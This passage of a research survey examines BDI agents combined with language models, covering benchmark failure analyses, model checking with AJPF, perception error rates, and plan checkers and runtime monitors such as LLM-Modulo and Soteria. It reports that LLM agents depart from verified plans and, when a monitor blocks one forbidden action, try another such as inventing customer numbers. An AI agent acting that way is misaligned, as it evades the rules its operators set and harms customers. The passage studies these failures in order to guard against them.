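The models had more trouble when Winikoff reversed the order of priorities so that exploring always came first. In one situation, both still chose to deliver food and water, which suggests that they relied partly on what would normally be sensible. A BDI agent would follow the order it was given whether or not it was sensible, which is an advantage only if the programmer intended that order.

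Winikoff then examined a harder test, the airline section of a benchmark called τ²-bench. A language model handles bookings and complaints under a written policy, while another language model plays the customer. He went through 50 published runs by Qwen3-Max, a model that scored 71% on this section, and found seven failures:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent applied the policy wrongly | 3 |
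| It passed the customer to a person unnecessarily | 2 |
| It apparently cancelled three flights instead of two | 1 |
| It was marked wrong, but seems to have followed the policy | 1 |

In one of the three policy errors, a customer wanted to cancel a booking that was more than 24 hours old and claimed that someone had already approved it. The agent compared only the dates and ignored the time of day, so it wrongly concluded that the booking was recent enough. In a BDI agent, one of the rules for cancelling might be:

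```
+!cancel(Booking) : hours_since_booking(Booking, H) & H < 24
    <- cancel_booking(Booking).
```

Ordinary code would calculate `H`, and the customer's claim would make no difference because the rule doesn't refer to it. Other rules would cover the policy's other grounds for cancelling, such as the airline calling off the flight. If no rule applied, the goal would fail and the booking would not be cancelled.

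However, the same check would work just as well inside the booking software, without any beliefs or intentions. Winikoff recommends a similar design, in which the language model runs the conversation and other software checks each action against the policy before the model takes it. His study therefore supports using explicit rules, which BDI agents have, but it didn't test a BDI agent.

The sample is also small, at 50 of the 200 runs. If the score of 71% covers all 200, about 58 failed, and Winikoff examined seven of those failures. The runs he examined had a success rate of 86%, so they were either easier than the rest or succeeded more often by chance.

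### Does a stronger model still need the structure?

If explicit structure mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its benefit should shrink as models improve. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of this. It adds two components to an ordinary ReAct agent. One checks each action before the agent performs it. The other keeps a summary of what the agent has established and prevents the agent from finishing until the summary supports its answer.

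DeReAct's summary is quite similar to a belief base. It contains only facts that the agent's surroundings support, and leaves out the model's unconfirmed reasoning. But DeReAct isn't a BDI agent, since it has no plan library and no separate intentions.

Vohra and colleagues tested this with three models on GAIA, the question-answering benchmark that Lawton and colleagues also used, and on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt and the gain over the same model in an ordinary ReAct agent.

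| Model | GAIA | Gain | SWE-bench Verified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.4% | +6.5 | 44.0% | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | +4.2 | 54.1% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.6% | +1.0 | 65.6% | −0.3 |

The gain was largest for the weakest model and disappeared for the strongest, where both differences are small enough to be due to chance. This trend is based on only three models. In the tests with the two weaker models, both extra components used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the weaker models may have benefited from its abilities as well as from the structure.

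The structure can also lower performance. When Haiku maintained the summary for Opus on GAIA, the score fell by three to five points, depending on how much of its history Opus was given. Haiku often lost important evidence and rejected most of the answers. The small gain in the table appeared only when Opus maintained the summary itself. A BDI agent faces the same risk if a weak perception module or translator fills its belief base, because even a good planner will then work from bad information.

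Agents with equal scores can still differ in how well evidence supports their answers. Vohra and colleagues looked at attempts in which DeReAct rejected at least one answer from Opus and then failed. On GAIA, the ordinary agent got some of these questions right, but only a fifth of those correct answers rested on evidence it had found. The rest were weakly supported or guesses. A language model made these judgments, so the exact share is uncertain. Someone who has to rely on an answer may still prefer an agent that finishes only when it has evidence, even if its score is no higher.

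### A BDI system that writes software tests

The most favourable result for a complete BDI system comes from software testing. At the 2026 EMAS workshop, Üstgel, Aşkın and colleagues presented a team of agents, built in JaCaMo, that uses a language model to write unit tests, which check that small pieces of a program behave correctly. The agents' goal is to reach a certain coverage, the share of the program that the tests run.

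After each round, the software finds parts that no test has reached and works out how to reach them. For instance, a program for the post room might treat a parcel differently if it is fragile and weighs more than 20 kilograms. If the existing tests include only light parcels, the agents can tell the language model to write a test with a heavy, fragile parcel. They then run it and repeat the process.

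The system reached its coverage target on all seven benchmarks and outperformed every method that Üstgel and colleagues compared it with. The difference was large by their statistical measure, with a run of their system expected to beat a run of another method more than 80% of the time.

This shows that a BDI system can make good use of a language model, but the explicit goals may not be why it succeeds. The hints about unreached code probably explain much of its success, and an ordinary program could send the same hints to the model in a loop. Coverage is also only a partial measure of test quality, because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right.

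The advantage may also depend on the language model. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, raise this question about test generation in general. Many test generation techniques exist because language models on their own often wrote tests that didn't compile or covered too little of the program. These techniques help less with a model that no longer makes those mistakes.

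### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same language model on the same tasks with and without the BDI layer, so they don't isolate what the layer contributes.

Researchers have made similar comparisons with other components. At the 2026 EMAS workshop, Islam, Yao and colleagues presented a water-pump controller that had learned by trial and error to keep costs down. When a BDI agent supervised it, the controller kept to the safety limits better than it did alone, at a similar cost. These results are preliminary, and the system did not use a language model. Esposito, Ricci and colleagues compared ordinary language-model agents with agents that had an added layer for memory and decisions, but they based that layer on a design called CoALA, not on BDI.

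Radeva and Cardoso had people play a cooking game with either a BDI agent or agents trained by reinforcement learning. The players found the BDI agent more predictable and its intentions easier to understand, a benefit that success rates don't measure. This could matter a great deal in a building where people and robots share the corridors, but the study doesn't show whether the benefit remains when a language model writes the agent's plans.

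A useful experiment would need at least four versions of the agent. In the first, the language model would act in a simple loop, and in the second it would also keep a written list of tasks. The third would add checks on each action, without explicit intentions. The fourth would be a BDI agent whose plan rules come from the same model and whose actions go through the same checks. All four would need the same token budget, since extra attempts can look like better planning.

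The experiment would also have to be fairly large. With 40 solvable tasks, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could confirm only very large differences. Vohra and colleagues used 165 questions with three attempts at each, but a gain of 4.2 points could still have been due to chance. If a BDI layer adds around five points to a strong model's success rate, detecting that gain would probably take several hundred tasks.

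Many of the tasks should change while the agent is working on them. Most benchmarks give the agent one goal and don't change it, so intentions make little difference. In a better test, the sender would cancel parcel 7 while the robot is in the corridor, or a more urgent request would arrive when the battery is nearly empty.

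## What can be proved about a BDI agent, and what does a learned component change?

Even several hundred tasks are only a sample of what an agent might meet, and someone who deploys a robot in a shared corridor may want a firmer assurance. A common argument for BDI agents is that they are predictable. This can mean that the same input always leads to the same action, that a person can anticipate what the agent will do, or that some stated property holds in every possible run.

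An agent can be predictable in one of these senses without the others. A neural network that always takes its highest-scoring action does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, but the people around it may have no idea what it will do. A robot that picks a free direction at random doesn't repeat itself, yet a proof may show that it never drives towards an obstacle it has detected. Office workers who have seen a robot stop for them a hundred times may rightly expect it to stop again, although nothing guarantees that it will.

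Jason by default takes the first applicable rule, so a Jason agent normally behaves the same way if it starts with the same beliefs and intentions and receives the same percepts at the same points in its cycle. On a real robot, the timing of percepts varies slightly from run to run, which can change the outcome. A language model adds more variation. Reusing a saved plan avoids the model's variation but doesn't correct a bad plan.

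### What players made of their partner

Radeva and Cardoso's cooking study, from the 2026 EMAS workshop, examines whether people can anticipate what an agent will do. It used Overcooked AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together in a shared kitchen. The BDI agent changed its strategy in response to the human cook's actions. In a controlled study, it also collaborated better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. That result is important because an agent can easily be predictable but useless, for example if it fetches onions regardless of what its partner is doing.

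The players' answers show how predictable the agent seemed to them. A stricter test would pause the game, ask players what the agent will do next, and count the correct answers, since people can feel that they understand a partner and still guess wrong. The study also doesn't cover language models, which can announce their plans. Those announcements may not help much, because the agents tested by Oota and colleagues often departed from their plans.

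### Checking the program itself

Model checking can show that a property holds in every run, which tests and user studies cannot. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies it to agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose plans have the same three parts as AgentSpeak's. In Gwendolen, a programmer can mark a goal as one to achieve, and the agent then keeps trying until it believes that the goal has come true. If `put_down` finished but the agent did not believe that the delivery had been made, it would keep trying.

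The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent program in a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever a run could continue in more than one way, AJPF saves the current state, follows one continuation, and later returns to try the others. Because it runs the agent program itself, AJPF checks the same program that will control the robot. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes an earlier method for AgentSpeak that translated the agent into the input language of a general-purpose model checker, so an error in the translation could have invalidated the result.

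Properties can refer to an agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A). The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "sooner or later". A useful property for the post robot would be:

```
□ (B blocked → ¬A step)
```

In words, whenever the robot believes its way is blocked, it does not take a step. AJPF defines A as the agent's last action, so a robot that stepped forward and only then noticed a box could fail this check. Whoever writes the property has to allow for that. In this example, A refers to the moment of acting.

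Suppose the programmer wants the robot to drive more smoothly and replaces r5 with a rule that takes two steps at a time:

```
@r12 +!at(Place) : not at(Place) & not blocked
     <- step_towards(Place); step_towards(Place);
        !at(Place).
```

The rule looks safe because its context condition requires a clear path. However, the interpreter tests this condition only once, when it selects the rule. During the check there is no camera, so the checker tries everything the camera could report after the first step:

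| Percept after the first step | Robot's belief | Next action | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing in the way | not blocked | second step | holds |
| obstacle | blocked | second step | broken |

AJPF can then show the programmer the run that violated the property. An ordinary test would reveal the mistake only if someone walked in front of the robot between the two steps.

Going back to one step per rule solves the problem as long as the robot has a single intention. With two intentions, the interpreter may select the rule in one cycle, use that cycle for the other intention, and take the step only after an obstacle has appeared. Gwendolen has a lock that keeps other intentions from interrupting.

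### 1,024 inputs at every step

This method needs no model of the building, because the checker tries every combination of percepts, however unlikely. In a test of a cruise control system, for example, it included cases in which the driver was braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report this.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no percepts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs at each step, which makes over a million possible sequences for two steps and over a billion for three. The checker doesn't have to follow every sequence to the end, because many lead to a state it has already examined, but each additional percept still doubles the number of inputs at each step.

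Dennis and colleagues encountered this problem when they checked a program for a satellite that must move to the middle of a line. Each thruster has a spare fuel line in case the first one breaks. The table shows how the check grew on a dual-core laptop.

| What can fail | Yes-or-no percepts | Combinations | States examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
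| Three thrusters | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 79 minutes |

The times are not strictly comparable because the properties differ. With one thruster at risk, Dennis and colleagues proved that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, provided that planning, movement and repairs succeed. With three at risk, they proved only that it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. They could not check the stronger property for all three thrusters in a reasonable time because it was too large. If each new percept doubles the number of inputs, a faster computer would make room for only a few more percepts.

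They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. This keeps the check smaller but leaves out some runs that could happen on a real satellite.

Even with these limits, the check found mistakes that testing had missed. The developers had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware faults, and in a laboratory, where they could push the satellites off course by hand. AJPF found situations that the plans didn't cover, such as a repaired thruster that reports a fault again, or a new fault after the satellite has given up its manoeuvre. The developers then added plans for these cases.

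How much a proof adds to good testing is still debatable. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, argues for proofs but also cites a study in which a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This is encouraging for simulation, but the study covered only bugs that had already appeared in the field, so it can't be used to estimate how many rarer bugs both methods would have missed. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) consider testing and simulation insufficient on their own.

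### Right, given what it believes

AJPF can prove that the post robot never steps forward when it believes its way is blocked, but it can't prove that the robot never hits anything. When the robot drove into the glass door, it did not believe anything was in the way, so the accident is consistent with the first property.

Dennis and colleagues openly replace the claim that nothing bad ever happens with the claim that the agent never believes something bad is happening. The second claim is much weaker, since a robot with its camera unplugged might never believe it had hit anything. But checking it tests whether the software makes the decisions a competent person would make with the same information, which matters when software replaces a pilot or driver.

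To say anything about the world, they add explicit assumptions. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for someone buried in rubble. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. Three assumptions are needed to conclude that it will actually find the person:

1. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
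2. Its beliefs about its own position are correct.
3. The person doesn't move.

If the third assumption is false, the person could crawl into a square that the robot has already searched. The advantage of this method is that anyone can read the assumptions and decide whether to believe them.

A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved that once this robot believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free. This is a guarantee about commitment, and a programmer can state it only because the agent keeps its intentions as explicit data. Nobody can prove that the robot will free the person, because it might never manage to clear the rubble.

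Sometimes a separate proof can supply the missing link to the world. For the cruise control system, Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars in a lane won't collide if each follows certain rules. One of these is to accelerate only when the gap to the car in front satisfies a formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and responds to the driver, and used AJPF to prove:

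```
□ (A accelerate → B safe)
```

The agent accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe. A complete argument would also need a property about braking, which the rules of Loos and colleagues require when the gap is too small, and it would need the belief `safe` to be true. In the simulation, ordinary code computed that belief from the cars' exact positions and speeds, but on a road it would have to come from sensors, and perhaps from a neural network.

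### A perception module that misses one obstacle in a hundred

The proof about blocked paths still holds if a neural network replaces the post robot's laser scanner, because the agent program stays the same and the checker has already tried every combination of percepts, including the wrong ones. The network's scores can be turned into beliefs in any way, as long as the agent receives only symbols on the checker's list. A vision-language model that is allowed to add any belief could produce symbols outside that list.

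The assumption that perception is correct, however, is now false. Suppose the network misses an obstacle 1% of the time, and the robot makes 100 decisions with an obstacle in front of it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is:

```
1 - 0.99^100 = 1 - 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%
```

A robot whose decision-making has been proved correct, but whose detector is only 99% reliable, will probably drive at one or more of the first 100 obstacles it meets. To keep the chance of any miss over those 100 obstacles down to 1%, the detector could miss only about one obstacle in 10,000.

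Errors often aren't independent. If 1% of doors are made of glass and the network always misses those, a robot that visits a single door 100 times has only a 1% chance of any misses. But if its door is glass, the robot hits it on every visit. The expected number of misses is still one, the same as with independent errors at a 1% rate.

The form of the property determines which errors are dangerous. The post robot moves unless it believes the way is blocked, so a network that reports nothing leads to a collision. The car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe, so it doesn't accelerate when the network reports nothing, but a false report that the gap is safe is dangerous. Programmers can therefore make an agent more tolerant of missing percepts by requiring positive evidence for risky actions, as r9 does with `~closed(Place)`, though the robot will then wait or inspect doors more often.

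Researchers can also include a perception network's error rates in the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures how often a network confuses one situation with another under each set of environmental conditions. It combines these rates with models of the controller and the system's movement to form a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. The analysis can then estimate how likely the system is to reach the state that represents an error.

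Error rates need to be measured separately for each condition. Suppose the post robot's network misses 0.1% of obstacles in daylight and 1.9% in the evening. The average is 1%, but the chance of at least one miss in 100 decisions is about 10% for a robot that works only in daylight and 85% for one that works only in the evening.

The measured rates are also uncertain. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that an error model fitted to data may be too optimistic, so an unsafe system could pass the check. For example, ten misses in a test with 1,000 obstacles suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over 100 decisions, the chance of at least one miss could then be from 38% to 84%, and a cautious designer would use the upper figure.

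Dennis and colleagues hoped to combine such figures with proofs about the agent. For example, they wanted to show that if an agent's sensors and actions are each reliable in 98% of cases, then in 97% of cases the agent will never believe that it is in a bad state. They had begun to connect AJPF to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. This result would still be about the agent's beliefs, so a further step would be needed to work out how often something bad really happens.

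### A plan generator changes the program

A language model that writes plan rules during execution causes a different problem. The proof covered every run of the original program, but adding a rule creates a new program with runs that the proof did not cover.

Suppose the post robot has the original one-step r5 with the condition `not blocked`, and no rule for a blocked path. When someone leaves a trolley in the corridor, no rule applies, and the agent asks a language model for one. The model may not realise why the programmer included the condition and write:

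```
@g3 +!at(Place) : true
    <- step_towards(Place); !at(Place).
```

The robot now drives at the trolley even though it knows the trolley is there. The property no longer holds, although the old rules are unchanged and even if g3 is last in the library. The agent calls the model only when no rule applies, so it uses the new rule in exactly the situations that the old conditions excluded, some of them deliberately.

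The checker can't deal with this by trying every possible plan, as it did with percepts. Ten actions give 111,110 different sequences of one to five steps, even without conditions or subgoals. The main problem, though, is that some of these sequences step forward when the way is blocked, so the check would fail even if it ran to the end. A program can respond well to any percept, but it can't ensure good decisions when an arbitrary plan determines its actions.

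The proof would still hold if the model had a more limited role. For example, the model could choose between applicable rules that a programmer had written. If the checker had tried all of these rules and not just the first, the property would hold whatever the model chose, though the model could still make the robot slow or unhelpful.

A language model call that lasts several seconds also conflicts with the assumption that reasoning takes no time. Someone could walk in front of the robot during the call, so the checker would have to treat the call as an action after which any percept may change.

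### Proving it again after every change

If a change invalidates the proof, the obvious solution is to run the check again. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* for robots that have to work for years while their hardware wears out. Their position paper sets out a research programme but does not report a working system.

The agent would keep a model of itself that lists what each of its actions requires and achieves. For a Mars rover, this might include the time and energy needed to drive between waypoints. If an action fails, the agent first treats it as suspect, then stops relying on it after repeated failures. A planner then looks for a replacement, such as another route. If there is none, the agent learns a new description of what its actions do. The planner patches the old plan, and AJPF checks the result before the rover continues.

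Stringer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms. Their design checks the patched plan instead, so the agent can learn by any method as long as the resulting program passes. The same check would work equally well for a plan from a language model. They also warn that the system may be unsuitable where it is dangerous to fail in order to learn, as it is for a drone. A controlled stop would be safer there.

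The published procedure for detecting failures compares an action's expected results with what the agent perceives while the action is still running. Taken literally, it would treat a drive to a waypoint as failed at once, because the rover isn't there yet. The design also assumes that all reports reaching the agent are correct, so it doesn't account for errors by a learned perception module.

Verification can also be slow. The satellite checks took between ten seconds and well over an hour, even though the programs were small. An hour's delay is often acceptable for a Mars rover, but usually not for a robot delivering a parcel in a busy corridor.

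Stringer and colleagues hope to find conditions under which a full recheck is unnecessary, for instance when a new action achieves the same results as the old one. Skipping the recheck is risky if the property names the action. Suppose the post robot's `step` wears out and the planner replaces it with `crawl`, which gets the robot to the same places. The robot then never performs `step`, so the property about blocked paths always holds but no longer restricts how the robot drives. Someone has to update the property along with the plan.

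More recently, at the 2026 EMAS workshop, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues presented a tool that automatically rewrites the structured argument for a system's safety whenever its formal specification or the results of a check change. They demonstrated it on a nuclear inspection robot. They have implemented the part for design time, but not yet the parts for checks during operation and later changes to the system.

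### Keeping the decisions in a verified agent

A designer can avoid repeating the proof by keeping learned components out of the decisions it covers. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes this for places such as nuclear sites, where designers must convince a regulator that a robot's decisions are sound. A BDI agent chooses between plans that people wrote in advance, and AJPF checks the agent before the robot is used. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

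Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that measures radiation in a store full of steel drums. All sensor information goes through the BDI agent and an attached explainer, which records it. If the rover turns away from waypoint B and drives to C, an operator can ask why and learn that the sensors reported an obstacle. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum. The explainer then has the agent evaluate an instruction to go there without carrying it out, and reports what would prevent it. This would help people anticipate the rover's behaviour, including in new situations. Luckcuck and colleagues had designed this architecture but not yet built it.

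Luckcuck argues in his earlier paper that a good architecture can stop the failure of a learned component from spreading to the whole system. This is easiest when the failure is visible, for example when a network stops responding. A false belief is harder to contain because the verified agent will act on it as specified. If the vision system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover will make a needless detour and accurately report that it believed there was an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, so the operator could catch the mistake. A picture wouldn't help if the network failed to see a drum, since the rover would have no obstacle to report.

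The architecture also brings back the original weakness of BDI agents, because the rover knows only the plans people gave it. Luckcuck and colleagues say in a footnote that their approach should also work for systems that learn new plans, as long as both the agent and the explainer can read those plans. The explainer could then explain a new plan, but the earlier proof would not cover it.

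## How can a generated plan be checked before and during execution?

Other software can test a language model's rule before adding it to a BDI agent's plan library, and can monitor how the agent uses it afterwards. Each check catches some mistakes and misses others.

Suppose the programmer has given the post robot three new actions for the locked lab: `take_card`, `swipe(Room)` and `return_card`. The receptionist lends the robot her key card on condition that it always goes back on its hook. That evening the lab is locked, so r8 doesn't apply, and a language model writes:

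```
@g4 +!enter(Room) : not unlocked(Room)
    <- !at(desk); take_card; !at(hall); swipe(Room);
       !at(desk); return_card; !at(hall); drive_in(Room).
```

Following the rule even seems considerate. One swipe unlocks the lab for the evening, so the robot returns the card before it delivers the parcel.

### Four checks that find nothing wrong

| Check | A mistake it would catch | Why g4 passes |
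|---|---|---|
| Parse the rule | a missing bracket | the rule is well formed |
| Compare its actions with the robot's list | `phone(technician)` | the robot has every action in it |
| Compare it with existing rules | a rule that also applies to unlocked rooms | r8 and g4 never apply together |
| Simulate it | swiping before fetching the card | every action is possible in turn |

The second check takes only a few lines of code, but the prototype by Ciatto and colleagues relies on an instruction in the prompt instead. The check can't detect a known action in the wrong place, such as a `stop()` after the first delivery.

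The third check compares rules, so it can miss conflicts between intentions. If two parcels for the lab arrive on the same evening, both deliveries will need the only card, even though neither rule is wrong.

The fourth check simulates the plan. The software starts with the card on its hook and the lab locked, then applies the action model to each step. The simulated robot ends up in the lab with the card back at reception. This check is useful because most of the failed plans in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues contained an impossible action. But it covers only the runs that someone chooses to simulate, and this run did not include a card that fails.

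### The card that doesn't work

If the card has expired, `swipe(lab)` fails. Jason then abandons the rest of the rule, including `return_card`, and the robot keeps the card.

A model checker can find this run if the action model allows actions to fail. The receptionist's condition becomes a temporal property:

```
□ (B has_card → ◇ B card_on_hook)
```

Whenever the robot believes it has the card, it must sooner or later believe that the card is back on its hook. Assuming that the robot can always drive to the desk and return the card, three actions can still fail:

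| Action that fails | Where the card is | Property |
|---|---|---|
| `take_card` | on the hook | holds |
| `swipe` | on the robot | broken |
| `drive_in` | on the hook | holds |

The software can send the failing run back to the language model, which might add a rule for the failure:

```
@g5 -!enter(Room) : has_card
    <- !at(desk); return_card.
```

The property now holds in every case, but g5 has introduced a worse mistake. When a failure rule finishes, Jason treats the failed goal as dealt with and continues the rule that posted it. The next step is `put_down(p7)`, so the robot leaves parcel 7 at reception and counts it as delivered. The proof is correct but does not rule this out, because nobody had stated a property about where parcels may go. Adding `.fail` at the end of g5 solves the problem, because the delivery then fails too and the robot keeps the parcel.

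### Watching the robot

A monitor checks each action against the rules just before the robot performs it, and can then compare the result with the action model's prediction. If the gripper signals success but a sensor detects no card, the monitor can stop the plan while the robot is still at the desk.

It can also detect problems that come from outside the rules the checker examined. Suppose the sender cancels the delivery while the robot has the card, and an older rule responds by dropping the whole intention. No failure event occurs, so g5 never runs. A check of only g4 and g5 would miss this.

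However, a monitor can't establish that the robot will never return the card, because the robot might still return it later. The programmer has to turn "sooner or later" into a deadline, such as "before the next delivery". The monitor can then stop the robot from starting another delivery before it returns the card, which at least limits the damage. Rules about what must come first are easier to enforce, because the monitor can block the action that would break them.

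### The model proposes and a checker decides

The best-known version of this division of labour for language models is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues described in a 2024 position paper. A language model proposes a plan, and external checkers test it. Any problems they find are added to the next prompt, and the process repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches a preset limit.

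Plan checkers have to be sound, meaning that they never accept a plan that breaks their rules. Any plan that passes is then correct by those rules, even if the language model that generated it is unreliable. A weak model may take many attempts to produce a plan that passes, or may never produce one.

As with a classical planner, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the model of the world is accurate. If `swipe` always works in that model, even a sound checker will accept g4. The programmer still has to foresee that a card can expire, even though she no longer has to write the procedure.

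It is still often worthwhile, because one fact about key cards helps to check every plan that uses them. A programmer with a complete action model could use a classical planner instead of a language model. The scheme is most useful when the programmer can state some important rules but not everything a planner would need. For example, the receptionist's condition is enough to reject g4 but not to work out how to deliver a parcel.

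A language model can also draft the checker's model, which is riskier than having it draft the plan. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the planning problems GPT-4o wrote in PDDL were well formed, but only 24.8% matched the meaning of the English description, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the review gives these figures its lowest certainty rating. Still, well-formed but wrong specifications are dangerous even when rare, because a checker will use them to approve bad plans.

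An early system of this kind, VeriPlan (Lee and colleagues, 2025), has a language model write a schedule and the model checker PRISM test it against temporal rules. Dantas and colleagues report that model checking improved plan quality and user satisfaction in a study with 12 users. VeriPlan's plans are lists of steps without branches, so a plan could not include one set of steps for a working card and another for an expired one.

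### Plans with branches

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines checks before and during execution. It presents a system for language-model agents that use software tools, for instance to change airline bookings. The system isn't a BDI agent, but its plans resemble plan rules closely enough to be useful here.

A Soteria plan consists of states connected by transitions. A transition performs at most one action and may have a guard, a condition that must be true for the plan to take it. In slightly simplified notation, and leaving out the driving, a plan for the post robot could be:

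```
FETCH:   call(take_card);         go to SWIPE
SWIPE:   ok = call(swipe, lab);   go to RETURN
RETURN:  call(return_card);       go to CHOOSE
CHOOSE:  if ok:   go to ENTER
         else:    go to GIVE_UP
ENTER:   call(drive_in, lab);     go to DONE

accepting: DONE      halting: GIVE_UP
```

In this plan, the agent stores the result of the swipe, returns the card either way, and only then decides whether to go in. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue.

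Common procedures become sub-plans. For example, an agent can handle a request to cancel a flight and refund the customer with one sub-plan for the cancellation and another for the refund. Every sub-plan has a contract, which states what must be true before it starts and what will be true after it finishes. The software verifies the inside of each sub-plan once and then uses only its contract.

### What Soteria proves before acting

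For each state, the software works out everything that must be true whenever the plan gets there. It combines the starting conditions, the guards along the way and the promised results of earlier tool calls. It then uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to prove three things:

1. Every tool call meets the tool's requirements.
2. The plan can't get stuck. For example, a plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old would fail, because neither covers a booking that is exactly 24 hours old.
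3. Every possible run follows the policy.

For the third proof, the software adds an imaginary logbook to the plan. It lists every call in order with its inputs and result, and records which earlier results each value came from. A rule from the airline's policy then becomes a statement about the logbook:

```
for every call that cancels a reservation,
  there is an earlier call that checks for flown flights,
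  with the same reservation number,
  which found that none had been flown
```

In an example by He and colleagues, a plan looks up a reservation, calculates its age and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. The plan never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights, so the Dafny verifier can't prove that it follows the rule about flights already taken. The software rejects the plan and returns the failed rule to the language model, which gets up to eight retries. If none of its plans passes every check, the agent continues with the one that came closest.

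The logbook also lets a rule require that a refund amount come from the reservation rather than be made up by the model. The software checks the logbook at the end of each path, so it can also enforce rules about what must happen after an action. One rule in the tests, which has the same form as the receptionist's condition, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it.

### What happens when the agent strays from the plan

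The language model that carries out the finished plan may not follow it. Soteria therefore has a monitor that adds each proposed call to the real logbook and blocks the call if the addition would break a rule. After a call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's contract. If they don't match, it stops the agent, because the proofs relied on that contract.

Normally the model receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. It may also take actions outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation the customer has just mentioned, as long as they break no rule. In a strict mode, it can take only the plan's next step. If the monitor blocks a call, the remaining flowchart shows the model what else it could do.

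Guidance of this kind seems to matter a great deal. In a study described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one forbidden action, the agents often tried another, such as inventing customer numbers. The study used two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated its figures. By contrast, the Agent-C system has the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

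### How much did verification help?

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. They compared it with four other agents: one with no safeguards, one that used a language model as a judge, and two with monitors but no verified plans. The table shows the best of these four alongside Soteria. A task counts only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

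| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests, while each of the other systems broke some. However, the researchers counted violations with the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The perfect score therefore shows that the monitor worked as designed, but not that the formal rules captured the whole policy. The rules also can't cover anything that doesn't appear in the tool calls, such as misleading a customer.

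The gains in completed tasks are more informative. Even when rule violations are ignored, Opus completed only 64% of the airline tasks without safeguards, compared with 88% under Soteria. On Toolathlon, however, Opus completed more tasks without safeguards (30%, many of them by breaking rules) than with Soteria (19%).

A second experiment added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

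| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone helped with one task out of 50 for the first model and none for the second. Most of the improvement came when the monitor was added. The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor with an unverified plan, so we can't tell how much the proofs contributed once the monitor was in place. The proofs may matter more for a model as strong as Opus, which this experiment did not include.

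The effect was probably weak partly because the model could depart from a verified plan. A BDI interpreter would have less of this problem.

Soteria also costs more in conversations, because the model writes a new plan after each message from the customer. With Opus, an airline task cost about 80 cents instead of 32. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

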